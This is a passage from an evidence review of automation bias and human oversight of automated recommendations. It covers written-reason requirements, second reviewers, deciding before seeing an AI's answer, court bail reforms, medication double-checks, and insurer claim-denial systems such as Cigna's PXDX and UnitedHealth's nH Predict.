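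The benefits officer's problem is closer to the fabricated theory than to the invalid inference, because "income over limit" is a logical ground for refusal and only the employer's letter contradicts it. Tao and colleagues recommend combining written reasons with prompts about what to evaluate and what evidence to seek, like the question about which document confirms the claimant's income.

Such a requirement need not take much time. Selective students spent about 22 seconds longer per suggestion when they had to write reasons. At that rate, an officer with sixty files a day would need an extra 22 minutes, though properly checking a long file would take more than 22 seconds. Some instructors in Australia already ask for more, requiring students to keep a log with 50 to 75 words on each AI output they accept or reject. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether people still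 write useful reasons after several months.

### Reasons that clinicians give for overriding alerts

Hospital records give some idea of how people respond when they are constantly asked for reasons. Prescribing software warns clinicians about problems such as a possible dangerous interaction between two drugs. Clinicians can override a warning, and can usually pick a reason from a menu or type one. The studies below looked at these warnings rather than AI recommendations, and they did not compare clinicians who had to give reasons with clinicians who did not.

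The largest set of records comes from two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff there selected no reason for 37.7% of about 4.2 million overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records that someone made the decision but not why. They typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "CCCC".

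Meaningful reasons can be hard to use too. In the primary care study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk or might not work properly together. The most common reason across all 496 was that the clinician would monitor the patient as recommended, which nobody can check when the clinician promises it. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but explained only 18 of those choices. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists the promise to monitor among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts.

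These records also show that asking for a reason does not necessarily make people follow a computer's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. They left the reason blank for 13% of those overrides and typed their own for 0.6%. Choosing a stock phrase takes a second or two, while changing a prescription may mean rethinking the treatment. In the override model described earlier, a reason that takes almost no effort to give barely changes the threshold. Many of the overrides may also have been correct, as most were in the primary care study.

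### Justifying an antibiotic prescription

Researchers have tested a more demanding requirement to give reasons in trials on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that the drugs cannot cure, which exposes patients to side effects and encourages resistant bacteria. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes the plan for a large American trial of three ways to reduce this prescribing. One, called accountable justification, prompts clinicians who prescribe an antibiotic for an unsuitable diagnosis to write a reason, which then appears in the patient's record.

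The trial randomly assigned whole medical practices to one of eight combinations of the three remedies, from none to all three. Accountable justification is part of four combinations, so researchers can compare practices with and without it while the other two remedies are balanced across the groups. The design doesn't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of being accountable for it, since colleagues who open the patient's record can read the reason.

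The wider evidence on antibiotics is fairly encouraging. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of eight randomised trials on children with respiratory infections, found that interventions involving accountability and performance feedback had more consistent effects than alternatives such as better communication with families. In the trials that reported on safety, prescribing fewer antibiotics did not lead to more repeat visits or hospital admissions. The review groups accountability with feedback, so it does not show how much written reasons contribute on their own.

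The same remedy may not work on AI recommendations. The researchers in the American trial suspected that clinicians already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway, so they wanted to change clinicians' motives. They also knew in advance which choice was usually wrong. When a diagnosis doesn't call for antibiotics, a rule that makes prescribing more troublesome pushes clinicians toward the right choice almost every time.

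The benefits agency does not know which of the system's refusals are wrong, so a rule that makes overriding more trouble will discourage the officer from correcting wrong refusals as much as from overturning sound ones.

### Kentucky's bail law

A Kentucky rule asks judges for a reason when they depart from a recommendation based on an algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. In 2011, court staff scored each defendant on a checklist of twelve questions, on which a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. An official then described the case to the judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes.

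Before June 2011, the official could choose whether to mention the risk level during the call. A new law then required the official to mention it and recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges who went against the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025).

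The duty to write down reasons was much narrower. *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011) gave defendants a $100 credit towards their bail for each day in jail, and required a judge who refused to release someone under that scheme to document the reasons in a written order. Another part of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required written reasons for refusing release on certain drug charges that would normally lead to probation. A bill in the Kentucky Legislature (2015) proposed "a written finding citing reasons specific to the defendant", which would have required much more of judges than two words on the phone.

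Judges became more lenient. In about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

Albright also compared defendants who scored just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The 6.2-point increase equals about 40% of the 16% rate of such release just above the cut-off. Some judges may also have started hearing the risk level only because the law required it. Allowing for that, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in release without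 money bail in these borderline cases to the recommendation.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame with the legislature if the person released commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, but nobody can see that a person who stayed in jail would have behaved well. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk tools to lower their professional risk seem to have reasoned similarly.

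Having to give a reason only when they disagree could push judges in the same direction, because giving one takes some effort and leaves a statement that critics can quote if the decision turns out badly. But the recommendation and the duty to give a reason began on the same day and applied to the same defendants, so the study cannot show how many of the 15 points, if any, came from that duty.

An earlier study of the reform by Megan Stevenson is even less able to separate the causes because, as Albright explains, Stevenson measured the effect of the whole package. The law was about 150 pages long and also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants judges saw. Albright excluded the offences affected by that change.

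Having to give a reason probably did little to deter judges from overriding the recommendation. The law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but on Albright's figures, judges followed that recommendation for just under half of them after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring the results, and that more than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016.

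Giving reasons also did not make judges consistent about when they departed from the recommendation. An earlier version of the study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A written reason such as "flight risk" does not let anyone check whether a judge has applied the same standard as a colleague in the next county.

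The extra agreement also can't all be called automation bias. The legislature wanted judges to release more people, and many of those releases may have been good decisions. Albright measured how often judges followed the recommendation, not how often they followed one that was wrong for the defendant.

### Documenting agreement and documenting disagreement

Which decisions need a reason also affects what an organisation can learn from its records. Suppose the benefits system recommends 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong. The officer overrides seven, five correctly and two mistakenly, so five claimants still receive a wrong refusal.

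If the agency requires reasons only for overrides, its manager has seven notes to read, two of them for overrides that were mistakes. The manager may well conclude that officers override too freely and ask them to be more careful. Officers wrote no notes for the five wrong refusals because they accepted those recommendations. Overriding can therefore look like the main source of error even when accepting wrong recommendations does more damage.

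| Reason required for | Choice with less paperwork | What the manager can read |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | Accepting | Seven notes, including both mistaken overrides |
| Acceptances only | Overriding | 93 notes, including all five wrong refusals |
| Every decision | Neither, unless one reason is easier to write | 100 notes, covering all seven errors |

Requiring a reason for every decision fills the gap in the records, but it doesn't make the errors easy to find. Ninety-three notes may all read "income over limit", and a manager who samples ten of them would find, on average, about one wrong refusal for every two such samples. If each note also had to name a supporting document, the manager could start with the notes that don't name one.

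Requiring reasons for accepting only one kind of recommendation makes sense when one kind of error is clearly worse. For example, an agency that considers wrong refusals much more harmful than wrong payments could reasonably require a reason only when an officer accepts a recommendation to refuse a claim, provided it can tolerate paying some claims it should refuse.

The students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues had to justify both acceptances and rejections, so they could not avoid writing by choosing one over the other. This may be why they accepted fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. The experiment had no group that justified only one kind of choice, so an employer that requires reasons only for overrides cannot expect the same improvement. Such a rule might even lead staff to accept more flawed suggestions, since accepting would spare them the writing.

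## Do compulsory checks, second reviewers or deciding before seeing the AI's answer catch more errors?

An agency can also order officers to verify every recommendation, have a second person review each decision, or hide the AI's answer until the officer has made an initial judgement. In experiments, ordering people to verify recommendations made little difference, and deciding first improved their initial judgements more than their final decisions. Second reviewers helped most when they worked separately from the first reviewer.

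### Ordering people to verify

In the second experiment of the NASA report, Skitka tested an order, an on-screen reminder and a second crew member in the same simulated flying task. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

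Skitka told some crews that they could check the automated aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. The remaining crews received the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

Crews told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Crews told they had to check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Crews told they had to check and also told about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect.

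An agency whose manual tells officers to verify every recommendation is giving them much the same instruction as the students received, but the officers have to read a file to follow it, while the students needed only a glance.

But the experiment was too small to show that the order was useless. If Skitka split the crews evenly, 32 received each kind of training, and the results are compatible with anything from the order preventing about 1.5 errors per crew to causing about 0.4 more. Skitka also reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the order alone, but the published averages and spreads suggest that difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that an order combined with an explanation works better than only mentioning that checking is possible.

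Nothing that Skitka tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense, because people who get an instruction from the aid at least know there is something to verify, while people who get none have to be watching the gauges already. Similarly, an officer who checks every flag in a file may still miss the supplement that the system did not flag. A rule against that error would have to require the officer to read the file regardless of what the system flagged.

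### Warning people about AI mistakes

Skitka counted errors but not how often the trained crews refused correct instructions, so the crews may just have become more suspicious. Vicente and Matute (2026) measured both in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They had 175 students play doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The students only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones.

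An AI labelled each of the 60 samples "positive" or "negative" and got 50 right. All ten mistakes were on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, so it consistently misdiagnosed one type of patient. Before starting, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. After these 60 samples, the students diagnosed 25 more without the AI.

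| What students read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples, where the AI was right | Errors on the AI's problem samples after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

The students who read "20% wrong" followed fewer bad recommendations and did about as well as the others when the AI was right, so they were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The evidence is limited, because the only significant difference was between this group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the AI-assisted task. By then the uninformed students were following the AI's mistakes more often than at the start, while the warned students had stayed cautious.

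The warning does not seem to have worked by teaching students how unreliable the AI was. Those who had read nothing guessed afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, the closest of the three groups to the true figure of 17%, but they still made the same mistake by following it. Perhaps the warning prompted people to look at each sample for themselves.

In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and show bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. The warning gave only some protection, because in a third experiment, warned people using the AI still made more errors than people without it.

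Some students kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was removed (last column of the table). This matters for any rule that relies on a reviewer's own judgement. An officer who has worked with a system for two years may have absorbed its errors. In that case, hiding its recommendation will not restore the officer's earlier judgement.

These students could see the right answer in the picture as soon as they looked properly. When the answer is harder to find, a warning may make people search more without choosing better. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, warned participants opened more pages but chose no better. A specific warning, such as "The system counts back pay as income", would probably help the benefits officer more than a general one, because the officer would know which letter to look for.

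### Why two people may check less than one

In Skitka's NASA experiment, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. The experiment could not confirm this because it did not record how often each person checked.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run the control room of a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system reported on one reaction chamber after another. To check a report fully, participants had to click on two readings while also ordering chemicals and changing the coolant. Some participants worked alone. The others were told that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same reports, and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

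People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125 reports, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the extra coverage that a second person should have brought. Over the 48 minutes, solo workers began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

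The system in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two similar experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than that of one person. But participants who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than solo workers.

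This is some of the most encouraging evidence for accountability in automation research. Expecting individual feedback was enough to remove the loafing. However, people then performed only as well as someone working alone, and people working alone with automated aids also make plenty of errors. A supervisor who knows the agency will score her approvals separately from the officer's may therefore check as carefully as if she were the only reviewer, but this result gives no reason to expect more than that.

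Requiring many signatures on an important decision may make errors more likely. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan that assumes each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### When the second reviewer can see the first one's answer

In an office, the second reviewer usually works after the first and can often see what the first decided. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether this matters. Participants searched 320 grainy images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden in a tenth of them. The images were blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much of each image they covered.

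In the first experiment, the second inspector in each pair did not see what the first had found. Neither inspector searched less than people working alone, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though these were rare (3.0 per pair across all the images, against 1.6 per solo inspector).

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw red squares around the targets, supposedly placed by their partner but actually placed by the software. The software marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant.

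Even so, seeing a colleague's answers did little harm here. In the last quarter, the second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, about the same as solo inspectors (3.2). The pairs found 67% of targets, almost as many as when inspectors could not see each other's results.

Other studies that Cymek reviews are less reassuring. When pairs checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, the second checker did much less checking if they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not if the verdicts were hidden. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already read the document. An officer or supervisor with a queue of files probably works in conditions closer to these than to those of someone whose only task is to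 search one image after another.

In Cymek's experiment, the red squares were never in the wrong place, so second inspectors had to find what their partner had missed but never had to reject a mark. A supervisor reviewing a wrongly refused claim has to contradict both a recommendation and a colleague's approval of it, which may be harder than finding something a colleague missed.

Two reviewers seem to check more accurately when they work separately than when they work together. In a simulated rail control task, 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and pairs whose members checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*). Accuracy was also higher when participants only had to match pieces of information than when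 they had to analyse and combine them, as benefits officers often do.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines. A systematic review summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two had not defined independent checking or had not measured whether nurses did it.

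One hospital in the Australian state of Victoria let a single nurse check medicines that had needed two. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, staff reported four administration errors in the following seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. Nine errors are far too few to show that one nurse is as safe as two. The comparison also relied on incident reports, and an error that both nurses miss may go unreported.

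*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses* reports a more positive result, attributing a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. Doses were omitted in 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions. Catching an omitted dose is rather different from catching a wrong one, because an omission leaves a visible gap in the record.

Studies of what nurses do in practice help explain the uncertainty. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. To meet this requirement, the nurses developed "primed" checks, in which the second nurse confirms an answer she already expects. One nurse said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers called the process performative at best.

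That argument is reasonable on most days, because the nurses had too little time and too few colleagues, and the chance of finding an error in a dose that had not changed for three shifts was tiny. The earlier model of when checking is worth the effort would predict the same behaviour. But if people follow a requirement only when an error seems likely, it will not catch unexpected errors.

Staff may also skip most of a check, even in a training exercise. In the simulated hospital room used in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants did a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show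 that the second nurse checked independently.

Some of the hospital studies may therefore have compared one check with one check plus a second signature. Truly independent checks could still prevent many errors, but a hospital cannot assume that requiring two signatures will produce independent checks.

### What two-person approval would need

The case for rules such as Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, under which two people confirm a result, is that the second person can catch errors the first misses. If each reviewer finds 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second will find 70% of the 30% that the first missed, so together they will find 91%.

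Two officers who see the same AI recommendation are likely to make related mistakes. If each officer alone would miss 50 of 100 wrong refusals, and their misses are unrelated, 25 get past both. But if 40 of the refusals come with an explanation so convincing that neither officer would question it, both officers miss all 40. Each still misses 50 overall, so each misses ten of the other 60, and one or two of those will be the same by chance. About 42 wrong refusals then get past both officers.

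Hiding the first officer's decision from the supervisor would remove one cause of shared mistakes, but both would still see the AI's recommendation. For an independent review, the supervisor would have to work from the file alone, like the outside auditor suggested earlier, without even the officer's written reason. If the AI also wrote the case summary and left out the employer's letter, both reviewers could make the same mistake however carefully they worked.

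The agency would also need to score the two reviewers separately and tell them so. It should avoid pairing a junior officer with a much-admired senior one if the junior can see the senior's answer, since people are most inclined to make less effort when their colleague is usually right.

If either of two reviewers can block a recommendation, adding the second catches more errors but also rejects more sound recommendations. Suppose 5 in 100 recommendations are wrong, and each reviewer catches half of them but also rejects 5% of the sound ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, adding the second stops 1.25 more wrong recommendations per 100 and 4.5 more sound ones. Sending disagreements to a third person, who rereads the file, would avoid many of those unnecessary rejections.

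All this takes at least twice as much staff time as one review. An agency could reserve it for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, or for a random sample of claims. For the rest, one careful officer may well be a better use of staff time than two who each assume the other has read the file.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cheaper way to get an independent judgement is to ask the officer to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes the officer think about the case. It should also prevent anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees.

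*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read seven witness statements about each of three defendants. For each defendant, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI also rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third.

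One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Both groups could choose a high, medium or low probability.

| Wrong AI rating, first experiment | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in own judgement | 37% | 66% |
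| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

People who had to judge the case before seeing the wrong rating did much better. But many abandoned their good judgements once they saw it, and their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, which was no longer significantly different from the other group's at that step.

Of the 74 people who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating, however, only ten ended up agreeing with its wrong rating. The published figures imply that another 32 chose "medium", which Agudo and colleagues counted as incorrect. The AI had made these people unsure without convincing them. An agency could use that doubt by letting officers refer a case to someone else, but a form that offers only "pay" and "refuse" would not record it.

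However, judging first made people less accurate when the AI was right. Only 35% of those who judged first got both of these cases right on their own, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's correct ratings.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, in three of which the AI's rating was wrong. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous statements and had people rate the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen the AI's rating gave 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, people who judged first averaged 80 and the others 71. The disadvantage of judging first when the AI was right did not clearly reappear, as the groups' judgements in those cases did not differ significantly.

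People who judged the cases before seeing the AI's answer again made no better final decisions. When confirming or changing the wrong ratings, 31% of them were correct in all three cases, against 30% of those who saw the AI's answer first. About a fifth of the first group and a quarter of the second accepted at least one wrong rating. Neither difference was significant.

Earlier experiments had found more benefit from deciding first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people chose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Those who decided before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate.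 So deciding first may help in some tasks, but an agency could not rely on it.

Agudo and colleagues draw a different lesson from their results. They suggest that the human should make the decision and the AI should give a second opinion, with an auditor or committee to settle disagreements. The officer would then have no chance to abandon their first judgement, but the system would need enough auditors to handle every disagreement, including the many in which the AI was right.

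### Doctors and a failing AI

The people in those experiments were not professionals and had no reason to think they knew better than an AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 48 participants. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

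All participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in testing. In the trial it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also combined the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference overall. In the last block, those who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

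The trial is much stronger evidence that deciding first did not help than that it did harm. The gap between the groups varied significantly from block to block, but with 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a 12.5-point gap in one block could be chance. The mismatched sounds and pictures also make the last block hard to interpret.

The doctors who decided first also had their unaided accuracy recorded. It did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, participants did worse than the AI. Once the AI's accuracy dropped, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

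Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers had not become worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

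### Why people give up a correct answer

Doubting oneself can be a sensible response to the information on the screen. Take an imaginary doctor who is right about 75% of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in two situations:

- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong: 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03

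On these figures, the AI is right in 24 of every 27 disagreements, or 89%, so the doctor should usually accept its answer. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 25% of disagreements, and the doctor should usually keep their own answer. The doctor's reasoning is the same in both cases, but in the second it relies on an outdated accuracy figure.

This is the strong form of automation bias, in which people see the contrary evidence and still defer. Deciding first makes people look at the evidence, but it doesn't help them judge how far to trust the AI when it contradicts what they saw. Feedback or a specific warning might. Neither Agudo and colleagues nor Schlicker and colleagues tested the rule together with a warning about the AI's errors, which seems worth doing.

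The rule could also help the organisation more than it helps the doctor. In the example, the doctor and the AI would disagree on 27% of recordings while the AI worked properly and on 50% after its accuracy had dropped. A hospital that stored every doctor's first answers could notice this change even though a single doctor might not. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. First answers would give them data to monitor, provided that doctors kept answering honestly instead of clicking "normal" to see the AI's answer sooner.

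### Letting people adjust the recommendation

Sign-off rules usually let a reviewer change a recommendation as well as accept or reject it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) examined how people use that freedom. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each teenager such as family background and favourite subject. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the estimate as it stood, while others could adjust it.

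People who could not adjust the estimate chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points and made people more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

Human review can therefore make people more willing to use an algorithm without improving its results. Ben Green has a similar worry about oversight policies, but his is about public acceptance of a system, while these participants were choosing a tool for themselves.

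However, the task gave participants little chance to improve on the model. They had only the nine facts that the model already used, they knew little about American schools, and they never found out how accurate their predictions were, so they could only add guesswork. The benefits officer has a better chance of improving the decision, because she can open the employer's letter, which the system may have ignored. An agency could limit the harm from guesswork by allowing officers to change a recommendation only when they can point to something in the file that the system missed or misread. But that would again make overriding more work than accepting, unless officers also had to name the document that supports a recommendation they accept.

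## What do the records show where sign-off is already compulsory?

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Employers usually don't know this, but some have years of records of real decisions that took effect only after a named person approved them. The best-documented examples come from American health insurers and from lawyers who sign court filings. Clinicians who approve AI-drafted replies to patients work under a similar rule, though their records contain less information about errors.

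### Cigna's batches of denials

Many American states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a process called PXDX. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022.

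Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software checks claims against a list of the illnesses for which the company accepts certain tests and treatments. It picks out claims that do not match, and doctors sign the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even at a minute per claim, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

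If the reporting is right, Cigna turned a compulsory review into a formality, which is a different problem from reviewers reading a file and then deferring to the machine. It is not quite automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the doctors had no contrary evidence in front of them and no time to look for any. Training them about the bias, or making them feel more responsible, would hardly have helped with a queue of that size.

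When Cigna denied a claim by mistake, the patient was left with the bill. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

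The history of PXDX also suggests that a review requirement can protect patients even when it catches no errors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore found it less expensive to pay claims for cheap tests. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for that test without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The time needed for review had discouraged Cigna from denying small claims, including some for tests that patients did not need, until PXDX reduced a signature to about a second.

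Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) admitted using PXDX to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it is an "algorithm". The company also argued that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how and when it uses PXDX, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

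The patients suing Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its policies promised decisions by a medical director. The judge has dismissed some of their claims. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict estimate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns software that may influence a case before a doctor reviews it. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, based on similar patients, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide federal health cover, mainly to older people. According to their insurance documents, clinical staff and physicians decide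 what the plan covers, but the plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide.

UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and describes two levels of review. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays and can extend coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors examines the patient's clinical information and decides. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

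Even on this account, the estimate can affect what happens to a patient. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review a stay, although UnitedHealth says they choose the final dates using their own clinical judgement. A short estimate could therefore lead to earlier and more frequent reviews. If medical directors wrongly ended cover in 5% of the cases they saw, a patient whose case reached them three times would have about a 14% chance of a wrong denial, compared with 5% for a patient whose case reached them once. So a shorter estimate could leave a patient worse off even if the medical directors judged every case without seeing it.

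The most damaging allegation is that naviHealth's coordinators risked discipline if they missed a target for matching the algorithm's estimates. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter post critical of the insurers, describes internal documents that set the 2023 target at keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, coordinators could depart from some estimates, but not consistently in the patients' favour.

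Under such a target, accountability would give coordinators a reason to follow the estimate, even if they distrusted it and thought a patient needed another week.

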